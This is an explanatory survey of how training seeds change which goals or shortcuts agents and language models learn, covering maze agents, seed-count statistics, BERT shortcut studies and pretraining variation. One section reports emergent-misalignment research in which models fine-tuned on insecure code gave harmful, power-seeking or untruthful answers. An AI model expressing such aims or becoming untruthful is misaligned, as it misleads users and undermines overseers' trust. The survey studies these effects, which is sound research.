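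One cue's lead would reinforce itself only if the agent's behaviour changed how useful that cue was compared with the other. This could happen in the textured mazes, where the background might hide the line in one channel but not the other. An agent that relies on green would succeed more often in levels where the green channel shows the line clearly, so it would collect more rewarded experience from those levels. That would effectively strengthen the green cue. From small starting values, a 10% increase in strength throughout training would have about the same effect as a 10% head start. On plain black backgrounds, both channels always show the line equally well, so this feedback is mostly absent, yet many agents there still preferred one channel. The feedback is therefore probably not necessary for the split.

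A limited search found no experiment that measured whether an agent's early preference for a cue changes its later experience in a way that strengthens that preference. The closest evidence is about how well agents perform.

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues found that agents tend to overfit their first experiences. They collected 100 data points from a simulated four-legged robot, updated the agent on them 100,000 times, and then returned to normal training. The agent still had not recovered after almost a million new data points. They describe a compounding process in which a poor agent collects poor data, which makes it harder to improve.

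In another of their experiments, however, they took an agent that had failed because it trained too many times on each piece of experience, and gave its stored data to a new agent with fresh random weights. The new agent learned quickly, so the data had been good enough and the problem was in the old agent's network. If the same were true of cues, an early preference would persist mainly through the weights and not through the experience the agent collected. Researchers have also since moved away from early overfitting as the explanation, and according to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they now favour more measurable causes, such as units that stop responding and weights that grow too large.

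There is also evidence that an agent's start matters less than we might expect. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger, 2021) trained pairs of agents on five simulated control tasks. The two agents in each pair shared starting weights and initial experience, but all later randomness was independent. If a good start led to a good result, the scores within a pair should have been similar, but their correlation was close to zero. With only ten pairs per task, the study could have missed a modest effect.

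"Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?" traced much of the variation in scores to runs that failed early because the network's outputs grew too large, leaving almost no gradient to learn from. A few changes to the network and the algorithm cut the average standard deviation of scores across 21 tasks by more than a factor of three. These failures have little to do with which cue an agent learns. Two agents with the same starting weights could get very different scores while relying on the same colour channel, or get the same score while relying on different ones.

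The pairing method would work just as well for preferences. Suppose 50 pairs of maze agents were trained, with the two agents in each pair sharing starting weights and first levels but otherwise training independently. If paired agents usually came to prefer the same channel, the start of training would mostly determine the choice. If they agreed only as often as unrelated agents, the randomness after that point would determine it, and the starting weights would be little help in predicting what an agent will pursue.

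## How is the spread of learned goals measured across many training runs?

Researchers treat each training run as one sample from all the agents a training recipe can produce, and do enough runs to see how the learned goals are distributed. Most of the steps below come from the fullest example so far, the maze study by Ramanauskas and Şimşek.

### The procedure

1. Fix the training recipe and record what the seed controls, which may be the starting weights, the training levels or both.
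2. Train many agents, changing only the seed, and keep all of them. Dropping the runs that went badly would change the frequencies that the experiment is meant to measure.
3. Check capability on held-out levels like those in training, and again in the conflict tests. An agent that wanders can reach the gem first half the time without pursuing anything.
4. Run several conflict tests, using the same held-out levels for every agent.
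5. Measure how often an agent touches an object by accident, and adjust the score that counts as full preference.
6. Plot each agent as a point, with preference on one axis and capability on the other.

If capable agents form two clumps at opposite ends of such a plot, the seed determines which goal an agent learns. If they form one clump in the middle, most of them have no overall preference. The position of an agent with low capability may not reflect a goal at all.

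Testing every agent on the same levels lets researchers compare two agents level by level. Suppose both reach the gem first in half the levels. If each goes to the nearer object, they will make the same choice in nearly every level. If their choices are unrelated, they will agree about half the time.

The test levels also have to distinguish between the goals, which random generation doesn't guarantee. In a maze environment that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, a mouse should find cheese, and the proxy goal is to go to the top-left corner. Each square has a 25% chance of being a wall, so in some test levels the mouse can't reach the cheese and even a perfect agent would score zero. The researchers therefore compare their agents with agents trained only on levels from the test generator, because the score of those agents shows roughly how much an agent can achieve.

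They also calculate the best possible score in a level to help choose training levels. If the shortest path to the cheese takes d steps and the discount is γ, the best score is γ^(d−1). Dividing an agent's score by this number would give a measure of capability that doesn't depend on how far away the cheese is.

### What an average can hide

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared training methods by plotting the usual mean and standard error over several seeds. They varied the share of training levels that separate the two goals, from none to 10% (with 100% as a baseline), and tested each agent on 256 levels, most of which separate them. Under the standard training method, the mean test score is low when such levels are rare in training. It recovers once they make up about 10% of training levels in two of the three environments, and about 1% in the third.

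The average is least informative partway through that recovery, where half-successful agents and two opposed groups can have the same mean.

Another of their plots shows that a single agent can succeed when the cheese is in some positions and fail when it is in others. Each map in the plot shows one agent's success at 122 cheese positions in the same maze. Agents trained on more separating levels succeeded at more positions. But each map comes from the first of eight seeds, so the other seven agents might have succeeded at different positions.

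The standard error doesn't settle the matter either. These two invented groups of eight agents would look identical on such a plot.

| Scores of the eight agents | Mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 0.04, 0.17, 0.30, 0.43, 0.57, 0.70, 0.83, 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

A standard error measures how precisely researchers know the mean, so it shrinks as they train more agents, even if the agents differ just as much. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of the number of seeds gives the standard deviation. Here that is about 0.32 for both groups, which is a large spread, but the eight individual points are needed to show whether the agents form two clusters.

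### How many seeds are enough?

Suppose three seeds all produce agents that follow colour, and let p be the share of seeds that would produce something else. The probability of getting three colour-following agents in a row is (1 − p)³, which falls to 5% when p is 0.63. So at 95% confidence, up to 63% of seeds could produce something else, and the most common outcome could be one that none of the three runs produced.

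For n seeds that all agree, the largest share that could still differ is

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Seeds, all in agreement | Share of seeds that could still differ |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A handy approximation for larger numbers is 3 divided by n.

Detecting rare outcomes takes far more runs. If one seed in 512 produces an agent like Agent-439, the white-line agent that preferred the gem, then 100 runs have only an 18% chance of including one. Even another 512 runs would include one only about 63% of the time. For a 95% chance, researchers would need about 1,530 runs, which would take about six weeks in the simplified maze on one graphics processor.

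Finding one such agent in 512 also gives only a vague idea of how common they are. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one seed in 20,000 to one in 90, and it doesn't account for the fact that the researchers found Agent-439 by searching. A cleaner method would be to search one batch of agents, write down a definition of the odd behaviour, and then count how often it occurs in a batch trained with new seeds.

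Common outcomes are easier to measure. If 30 of 100 agents go for the gem, the true share is probably between 21% and 40%. Comparing two training recipes is harder than measuring one. If 30% of agents go for the gem under one recipe and 50% do under another, researchers need about 93 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### Separating real differences from test noise

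Two agents can get different scores on a test because they behave differently, or because the test is short and one was lucky. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, worked out how to tell these causes apart for image classifiers. Jordan trained a small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed. After 64 passes through the data, the networks averaged 94.42% on the 10,000 test images. The standard deviation was 0.149 percentage points, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points.

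Keeping the best seed would have gained little in Jordan's experiment. When Jordan split the test images into two halves, the quarter of networks that scored highest on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. Nearly all of their advantage on the first half was luck with particular images.

To estimate how much the networks really differ, Jordan starts from the variance of their scores and subtracts the part that chance on individual images would produce:

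true variance = n/(n − 1) · [ Var(score) − (1/n²) · Σ Var(xᵢ) ]

Here n is the number of test images, xᵢ is 1 if a network gets image i wrong and 0 otherwise, and every variance is taken across training runs. The sum gives the variance that the scores would have if mistakes on different images were independent. Any variance beyond that means that some networks do better or worse on many images at once.

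For the fully trained networks, this chance component alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149, and the estimated true standard deviation is just 0.033 points. For networks trained for only four passes, the observed standard deviation was 0.56 points. Chance alone could produce 0.22, so the estimated true standard deviation is 0.52.

Jordan notes that the proof assumes nothing specific about errors, so the same formula should work for preferences if xᵢ records whether an agent reached the gem first in level i. If half the agents reach the gem first in 80% of levels and half in 20%, the standard deviation is about 30 points. Testing each agent on 1,000 levels adds only about 1.3 points of noise, so nearly all of the spread comes from real differences between agents. With 20 levels per agent, even identical agents with no preference would show a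 standard deviation of about 11 points, which a researcher might mistake for diversity.

Testing each agent on more levels can't make up for having too few seeds. In the same divided population, testing 10 agents on 1,000 levels each estimates the average preference with a standard error of about 9.5 points. Testing 100 agents on 100 levels each takes the same number of episodes but reduces the standard error to about 3.0. Langosco and colleagues measured an 89% preference for the gem, but its standard error of about 3 points reflects only the number of test mazes, not the variation between seeds.

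The small true variance that Jordan found applies to test images of the same kind as the training images. Jordan found two exceptions, unstable fine-tuning of a large language model and a change in the type of test image. For the second, Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested them on five sets of images.

| Test images | Estimated true standard deviation (percentage points) |
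|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, meant to match ImageNet | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

The last three sets were deliberately made to differ from the training photographs, and on these the networks really did differ in quality. Jordan estimates that on ImageNet-Sketch, every 50 runs will on average include two networks whose accuracies are more than a percentage point apart. The reason for the extra variance is unknown. Accuracy doesn't show which cues the networks used, but these results show that the seed can seem to make little difference on familiar images and matter much more on unfamiliar ones.

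A network's success on one unfamiliar set also poorly predicted its success on another. The strongest correlation was between ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many sketch-like images, but even there one score accounted for only 14% of the variation in the other. For every other pair, the figure was below 1%. This is a good reason to run several conflict tests, because an agent's result on one may poorly predict its results on the others.

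### Which random choice made the difference?

To find where a spread comes from, researchers can give each source of randomness its own seed, then vary one seed and hold the rest fixed. Jordan did this for the starting weights, the order of the images and the random alterations applied to them (such as flipping), with 4,000 runs for each design.

After one pass through the data, varying just one of the starting weights, the image order, and the image alterations produced 25–40% less variance in accuracy than varying all three. After 64 passes, varying only the starting weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, compared with 0.160 for all three together. Varying only the image order or only the alterations had about the same effect.

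Researchers therefore can't divide the final variance into shares for each source, since each would account for nearly all of it. Training seems to amplify any early difference until it has its full effect. Jordan also confirmed Summers and Dinneen's finding about tiny changes. Multiplying one starting weight by 1.001 produced a network that disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images after 128 passes, compared with 5.19% for two networks with different seeds.

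For learned goals, it is more informative to pair each of ten sets of starting weights with each of ten sets of training levels, especially if researchers train two agents on each combination, with different seeds for everything else, such as the choice of moves during training. That makes 200 runs, or about five and a half days on one processor in the simplified maze. Researchers would then be able to tell what decides an agent's preference by comparing which agents agree.

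| Which agents tend to share a preference | What decides it |
|---|---|
| Those with the same starting weights, whatever their levels | Starting weights |
| Those with the same levels, whatever their starting weights | Training levels |
| Only those with both in common | The particular combination |
| Not even those with both in common | Later randomness |

Training only one agent per combination would make the last two rows indistinguishable. Jordan's results on individual answers are weak evidence that goals also depend on later randomness, because two networks can disagree on 5% of images and still rely on the same cue.

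### When the seed matters more than the reward

Variation between runs can also mislead researchers who compare training objectives. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights, to decide whether an assistant should speak up or stay silent during a group conversation. The model writes out its reasoning before it decides. One reward function gave credit only for correct decisions. The other added a 30% bonus when a correct decision also depended on the written reasoning, to test whether the bonus would make decisions depend more on that reasoning.

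The test measures how often a decision changes when the reasoning is either cut off halfway or replaced with neutral filler text. If the content of the reasoning matters, keeping half of it should change fewer decisions than filler does. The "dependence gap" is the rate of changed decisions with filler minus the rate with cutting. Before training, filler changed 40.3% of decisions and cutting changed 27.7%, a gap of +0.126.

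They then trained the model three times with each reward, changing the seed.

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
| With the bonus for using its reasoning | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

With the simpler reward, the gap changed sign from one seed to another. All six gaps were statistically significant when the researchers treated each test item as a separate observation, so with only one run per reward they could have reported a confident result in either direction. Of the nine possible pairs with one run from each row, six favour the bonus, two favour the simpler reward and one is a tie.

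Mendi and Bent conclude that the variation between runs exceeded the difference between the rewards, and that researchers should count training runs rather than test items when they compare objectives. With more test items, researchers could measure each of the six models more precisely, but they would learn nothing more about what another run would produce.

However, three runs per reward are too few to show that the bonus has no effect. The difference between the two means is 0.056, with a standard error of about 0.054. There are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so one time in ten, chance alone would produce two groups whose results don't overlap. The dependence gap measures how a model reaches its decisions, not which goal it pursues, so these results illustrate the statistical problem but are not evidence that the seed changed the model's goal.

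### Differences that the tests do not expose

The main limit of testing a population of agents is that it finds only the differences its conflict tests bring out, however many agents there are. If Ramanauskas and Şimşek had tested their first agents only against a red line and never a green one, training 10,000 of them would have produced a very precise but misleading estimate of what the agents had learned.

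Even that tiny maze allows many tests. Seven colours are visible on a black background, and with two shapes they make 14 objects and 91 pairs of different objects. The search through 512 agents covered 11 pairs and left out changes such as larger mazes, three objects at once, or a moving target.

Researchers could partly get around this by generating a wide variety of unusual levels, running all the agents on them, and inspecting the levels where capable agents go to different places. This could uncover cues nobody had thought to test, though only in the kinds of level the generator can produce.

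Comparing the agents only with one another would also miss any proxy goal that every seed leads to. If all the agents run to the corner, they agree in every level and the measured spread is zero. To catch this, researchers also have to compare the agents with the behaviour the designer intended.

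## Does the seed also change how larger models and language models generalise?

When only the seed changes, image classifiers and language models far larger than the maze agents also finish training with nearly the same score but behave differently, at least on unfamiliar inputs. Most of this evidence is about accuracy or the rules a model uses to reach an answer, and very little is about goals.

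The results also depend on which seed the researchers changed. Developers usually pretrain a language model to predict words in a huge collection of text, then, in a shorter stage, fine-tune the pretrained weights for a particular task. Changing only the fine-tuning seed leaves the pretrained weights the same, so it can reveal only part of the variation that retraining the whole model would produce.

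### Damaged photographs and an unfamiliar camera

D'Amour and colleagues introduced underspecification with simple examples, but most of their study is about full-sized networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the seed. They also took a larger network already trained on another image collection and fine-tuned it 30 times, varying the seed and how they drew the new starting weights. Then they tested every network on ordinary photographs and on photographs damaged by a program. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in percentage points.

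| Test photographs | 50 copies of ResNet-50 | 30 fine-tunings of the larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |

Two ResNet-50 runs picked at random would typically differ in accuracy by about 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and by almost 3 points on pixelated ones. A run's accuracy on ordinary photographs also poorly predicted its accuracy on damaged ones. The larger network was more accurate on every test, but its runs were not consistently more alike. Compared with ResNet-50, the spread between runs was smaller on pixelated photographs but more than twice as large on photographs with altered contrast.

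The medical example has fewer runs but more obvious practical consequences. The researchers fine-tuned ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the starting weights of the fine-tuning stage. The training photographs came from four types of camera. On a fifth type, the models' scores varied more than on the standard test. Some extra variation is expected, since there were only 287 photographs from the new camera and 3,712 in the standard test, but the difference in variation was still statistically significant after allowing for the sample sizes (p = 0.007).

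Two of the ten models were almost equally well calibrated on the four familiar cameras, but their calibration clearly differed on the fifth. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A clinic with the fifth type of camera could therefore have received a better or worse model depending on the seed, and a test on the four familiar cameras would not have revealed which.

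These results cover only accuracy and confidence. The researchers did not identify which features of the photographs each network used, so the networks may have relied on different cues, or on the same cues with different success.

### One hundred copies of BERT

The rules that a model follows are easier to identify in language. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Every copy began with the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples.

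All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples of the same kind. On average, a pair of models gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples.

In the training data, pairs in which the first sentence implies the second tend to share many words, so a model can do fairly well by checking for shared words and ignoring their order. McCoy and colleagues tested for this shortcut with pairs where it gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. On pairs like this, with the subject and object swapped, the 100 models scored from 0% to 66.2%. A model that always relied on shared words would score 0%, and guessing would score 50%.

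The test covered other constructions too, and the effect of the seed varied a great deal between them.

| Construction in the first sentence | Lowest score | Mean | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase ("the judge behind the manager") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause ("the banker who the tourists saw") | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
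| Passive ("were helped by the managers") | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The seed made almost no difference on passives, where all 100 models failed, but it made a large difference on the other four constructions. The same set of models can therefore behave almost identically on one kind of sentence and differently on another, just as image classifiers always chose colour in some experiments while maze agents split between colour channels. Even the best scores were not far above guessing, so the models differed in how much they relied on shared words, but none had fully learned to use word order.

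Trusting shared words is a rule of inference rather than a goal, because the model is not trying to bring anything about. The case otherwise resembles the yellow line, in that two rules gave similar results in training and the seed affected which one a model followed when they disagreed. McCoy and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that is even more similar. It trained each of six types of network 100 times on artificial data that fitted two different rules. Some types followed the same rule in every run. For others, some runs strongly favoured one rule and some strongly favoured the other.

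### Two regions of the loss surface

Do the models that trust shared words and the ones that don't represent two kinds of solution, or just two ends of a smooth range? Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined the same 100 models by mixing their weights. They took two models with weights θ_A and θ_B, combined them in some proportion α, and measured the loss L of the resulting network on the ordinary task. The barrier between the two models is the largest amount by which the mixture is worse than expected from its ingredients:

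barrier = max over α of [ L(αθ_A + (1−α)θ_B) − αL(θ_A) − (1−α)L(θ_B) ]

If the barrier is close to zero, a straight line through the space of weights connects the two models without passing through worse networks.

Juneja and colleagues compared the five models that did best on the shared-words test with the five that did worst. There was usually little or no barrier between two models from the same group, but a large one between models from different groups. The researchers then sorted the models into two clusters using only the loss on the ordinary task, and a model's cluster predicted its score on the shared-words test fairly well. Models in the larger cluster were sensitive to sentence structure, though some used other shortcuts that depend on it, while models in the smaller cluster treated a sentence more like an unordered bag of words.

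A barrier of this kind also appears in the three-layer network with two cues from the section on symmetry breaking. A model that relies entirely on the first cue has u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0, and one that relies entirely on the second has the reverse. Both have zero loss. Halfway along the straight line between them, u₁ and u₂ are both 0.5, so the output is 0.5³ + 0.5³ = 0.25 instead of 1, and the loss is about 0.28. A curved path that keeps u₁³ + u₂³ equal to 1 avoids the barrier, so these results are compatible with the curves that Scimeca and colleagues drew between networks that used different cues.

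Longer training didn't reliably make the two kinds of model more alike. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned models to recognise paraphrased questions and tracked them during training. These models also fell into two clusters. Some word-matching models near the border drifted towards the better cluster, but models near the middle of either cluster settled more firmly there. This is an example of path dependence, meaning that the outcome of training depends on its random details.

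The two clusters are not sharply separated. Models near the border behaved a little like those on the other side. The two clusters also scored somewhat differently on the ordinary task, so a careful researcher might have noticed a small difference without the special test.

The difference seems to be mostly in the last few layers. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, took the ten best and ten worst models on the shared-words test and joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. Joining a good model to a bad one barely reduced accuracy on the ordinary task if the join came early. If it came after about three quarters of the layers, accuracy dropped considerably, whereas joining two good models or two bad ones still barely reduced it. But all 100 models had started from the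 same pretrained BERT, which could be why their early layers remained interchangeable. Models with different pretraining seeds might differ in much earlier layers.

### Changing the pretraining seed

McCoy and colleagues guessed that their models would have varied even more if they had also repeated the pretraining. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT-large, which has 340 million weights, five times and fine-tuned each resulting model 20 times per task.

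One task was to work out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. The sentences made the answer clear, but a model could also rely on stereotypes, such as by linking "she" to a nurse more readily than to a mechanic. The researchers measured the correlation between each model's answers and the actual share of women in each profession. A correlation of 0 would mean that the model's answers were unrelated to these shares, and a correlation of 1 would mean that its bias matched them perfectly.

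The models' accuracy on the ordinary version of the task was between 96.0% and 96.5%, but their gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 between different types of model, so changing the seed affected the correlation about as much as changing the type of model. On a second task, judging how similar two sentences are, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Accuracy was hardly related to gender correlation on either task, so picking the most accurate run would not have reliably avoided a biased one. Models with the same pretraining seed tended to have similar correlations, especially on the pronoun task, which suggests that some of the bias came from pretraining and remained after fine-tuning.

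Five pretraining runs are too few to estimate the spread well. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained the smaller BERT-base 25 times, varying the starting weights and the order of the data, and released all the models. They warn that a finding about one pretrained model may not hold for the training recipe in general. They propose a statistical method that repeatedly resamples both the pretraining seeds and the test questions, so that the estimated uncertainty accounts for both. In a case study, they used it to measure how a change to the training data affected gender bias in a task of the same kind as the pronoun one. They report that the method can measure effects that a study of one model might miss.

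An average over professions can also make two models look more alike than they are. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) compares pretraining runs of RoBERTa, a similar language model. Bias scores for individual professions had a correlation of only about 0.60 between runs with different seeds, so one run's scores accounted for roughly 36% of the variation in another's.

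Like the shared-words rule, a gender stereotype is a shortcut for interpreting a sentence, not a goal like those the maze agents learned. These results still show that changing the pretraining seed can affect which shortcuts a model takes, even when the fine-tuning is identical.

### Do larger models vary more?

One comparison suggests that the seed does affect how larger language models generalise. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The standard deviation of the test scores was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. After removing the variation expected from luck on individual test questions, Jordan estimated true standard deviations of 0.21 and 2.08 points, which is about 100 times as much variance for the larger model. Some BERT-large runs differed by more than 15 points.

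Size is probably not the whole reason. The BERT-large models that D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned on the sentence-pair task of McCoy and colleagues all scored between 83.4% and 84.4%, which is as consistent as BERT-base. Jordan describes the unstable fine-tuning as pathological and cites researchers who recommend raising the learning rate gradually at the start and training for longer at a lower rate. The instability therefore looks more like an optimisation problem, in which some runs go badly, than a choice between two equally good solutions. It also concerns accuracy on ordinary test questions, so it doesn't show whether the large models followed different rules.

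### Insecure code and broad misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the closest this research on language models comes to learned goals. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, including that it wished to take over the world. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested how reliably this happens by repeating the experiment on GPT-4o, where they found the effect again, and on 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights.

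Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned every open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and separately on secure code, using two seeds. They gave each fine-tuned model the beginnings of 240 sentences on topics such as deception, power-seeking and self-preservation, and had it finish each one three times. Another language model scored the 720 completions from 0 to 10, with 10 for a fully aligned answer. Two judge models agreed only moderately on a sample of 100 completions. They counted a model as misaligned if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version.

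Two of the 12 open models met this standard with both seeds, three met it with one seed, and seven met it with neither. The table gives the difference in score between the secure-code and insecure-code versions, with an asterisk where it was statistically significant. "Base" models are versions that the developer has not yet trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Weights | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
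|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

The division into consistent and inconsistent models is rather coarse. With seed 100, Llama-3.1-70B's difference of 0.99 was almost the same as Qwen3-235B's 1.02, but only Qwen3-235B's was statistically significant. A result that is significant with one seed and not the other can therefore come partly from noise in the test.

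The difference was also larger with seed 200 for all five models. If the two seeds had been equivalent, the same seed would have given the larger difference for all five only one time in 16. Each seed may have fixed one order of training examples for every model, and one order may have been worse than the other, but five models are too few to rule out chance.

Two seeds are also too few to conclude that the other seven models are safe from the effect.

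Larger models were more severely affected. Across 13 models, the correlation between a model's size and the difference in score was 0.67 (p = 0.012), but much of it depends on a few models with more than 200 billion weights. Schreiber and Goldstein also had to take GPT-4o's size from an outside estimate. The correlation is with the strength of the effect, not with how much it varies between seeds, which two runs per model can't measure well.

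The clearest sign that the seed mattered may be when each model's truthfulness began to fall. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned models to write insecure code, saved each one about every five steps, and checked how truthfully it answered a set of factual questions. With seed 100, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base fully learned the task before its truthfulness fell, but with seed 200 its truthfulness started to fall when it had learned only 5.9% of the task. The seeds had the opposite effect on Llama-3.1-70B, which learned 93.2% of the task before its truthfulness fell with seed 200, but became less truthful with seed 100 before it had made any measurable progress on the task.

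When the researchers fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, every one became significantly more misaligned. This fits the idea that the seed matters less when the training is more closely related to the behaviour. Insecure code is only distantly related to questions about violence or power, so whether training on it changes a model's answers to them may depend more on chance.

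It isn't clear that these models have acquired goals. A model may complete a sentence with a violent plan, but the experiment gave it no opportunity to pursue that plan. A maze agent, by contrast, shows its preference through what it does over many steps. These results are therefore about what the models express, which may not match what they would pursue as agents.

### A lottery in pretraining

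In DeepSeek and the other open models, both runs started from the same pretrained weights. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, varied the pretraining seed instead, using models small enough to train hundreds of times. They pretrained 278 six-layer transformers on artificial statements about 5,175 cities, for example giving the distance between two of them. The statements used code names for the cities and never included coordinates, so a model had to infer the map from the statements.

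The researchers then fine-tuned each model on a new task, which was to give the angle between two lines that each joined a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test questions mixed cities from both groups, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle. A random guess would be right about 6% of the time.

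All 278 models finished pretraining with losses within 5% of each other, but their scores on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 models scored 0.30 or more, and 216 scored too low for the researchers to count the result as real generalisation. On new examples of the kind the models had been fine-tuned on, the median score was 0.89 and models that failed the mixed test often did well, so those examples would not have separated the groups.

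Choosing the models with the lowest pretraining loss would not have helped much either. Only two of the 27 best by that measure were among the 15 that generalised well, about as many as picking at random would give.

Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 seeds each. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except for models on the borderline of generalising. In another experiment they combined the starting weights of ten runs with the data orders of ten runs. Neither the weights nor the data order of a good run reliably produced good results in new combinations, so success depended on the particular pairing. A maze agent's preference may also depend on this pairing, though nobody has run the same experiment on the maze agents.

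To find out what a good seed provides, the researchers copied part of a good model into a poor one. They continued training the poor model on ordinary pretraining text while pulling the activity in its fifth layer towards the good model's, by adding this penalty:

L = ‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²

Here h₅ is the activity in the fifth layer for a text x, θ is the poor model's weights and θ_teacher is the good model's. The penalty stayed on during fine-tuning. Two poor models from the bottom of the range rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Training a poor model to imitate the good model's outputs instead left it at 0.07, even though the two models then predicted the same next character more often. The good model's advantage was therefore in its internal map of the cities, which imitating its outputs on ordinary text didn't transfer.

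Yang and Park then turned to real language models from the public Pythia family. Two Pythia sizes, with 160 million and 410 million weights, come in ten versions each that differ only in the pretraining seed. Yang and Park fine-tuned these models on facts about invented people, such as which city a person lives in and which country that city is in, and tested whether the models could combine two facts they had learned separately. Scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the ten smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 across the ten larger ones.

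At the smaller size, copying the tenth layer of a strong model raised the weakest model's score from 0.222 to 0.403. Some of this gain came from holding the layer steady during fine-tuning, because pulling the weak model towards its own original activations gave 0.256. At the larger size, copying from a deep layer beat this control in 22 of 24 settings, but copying from early layers added nothing.

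This is strong evidence that a pretraining seed can limit what fine-tuning achieves, although the spread was narrower in the real language models than in the artificial ones. Yang and Park's scores all measure accuracy, so their experiments don't test whether a pretraining seed also affects which of two goals a model acquires in fine-tuning.

### What a second training run would show

The studies of language models cover many seeds and a wide range of sizes, but not in the same experiment.

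| Study | Largest model | Seed that changed | How the runs differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues | BERT-base, 110 million weights | Fine-tuning | Rule for judging sentences |
| Sellam and colleagues | BERT-base, 110 million | Pretraining | Scores on standard language tasks |
| D'Amour and colleagues | BERT-large, 340 million | Both | Rules and stereotypes |
| Yang and Park | Pythia, 410 million | Pretraining | Accuracy in combining facts |
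| Schreiber and Goldstein | DeepSeek-V3.1, 671 billion | Fine-tuning | Harmful or untruthful answers |

DeepSeek-V3.1 is about 1,600 times the size of the largest model in the table whose pretraining was repeated. Companies rarely pretrain a frontier model twice with the same recipe because of the cost. Even BERT-base, which is tiny by current standards, took four and a half days per run on 16 of Google's specialised chips. Yang and Park say they don't know whether their lottery exists in larger pretraining runs.

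Larger models might differ less between seeds because they learn from more varied text, which probably contains more examples in which a shortcut and the intended rule disagree. A few such examples greatly reduced the misgeneralisation of the CoinRun agents. However, the larger image network still varied between runs on damaged photographs after learning from far more images. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that as models grow, the features that training leaves undetermined might account for more of the remaining room for improvement.

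It is also unclear which stage of training would contribute most. In Yang and Park's artificial world, the pretraining seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed. But in the experiment with 100 copies of BERT, one score ranged from 0% to 66% when only the fine-tuning seed varied. Frontier models also go through reinforcement learning, and none of the language-model studies in the table repeats that stage with new seeds.

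Comparing successive releases from one company can't show whether the seed affects how a model generalises. The company usually changes the data, model size or training method between releases, and any of these could explain a difference in behaviour as easily as the seed could.

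## Can anyone predict which goal a training run will produce?

A developer might want to forecast the share of seeds that will lead to each proxy goal, or the goal that one particular run will produce. The share is a property of the training recipe, so studying the recipe could in principle be enough to forecast it. But every seed uses the same recipe, so forecasting the goal of a particular run also requires information from that run, such as its starting weights or its behaviour partway through training.

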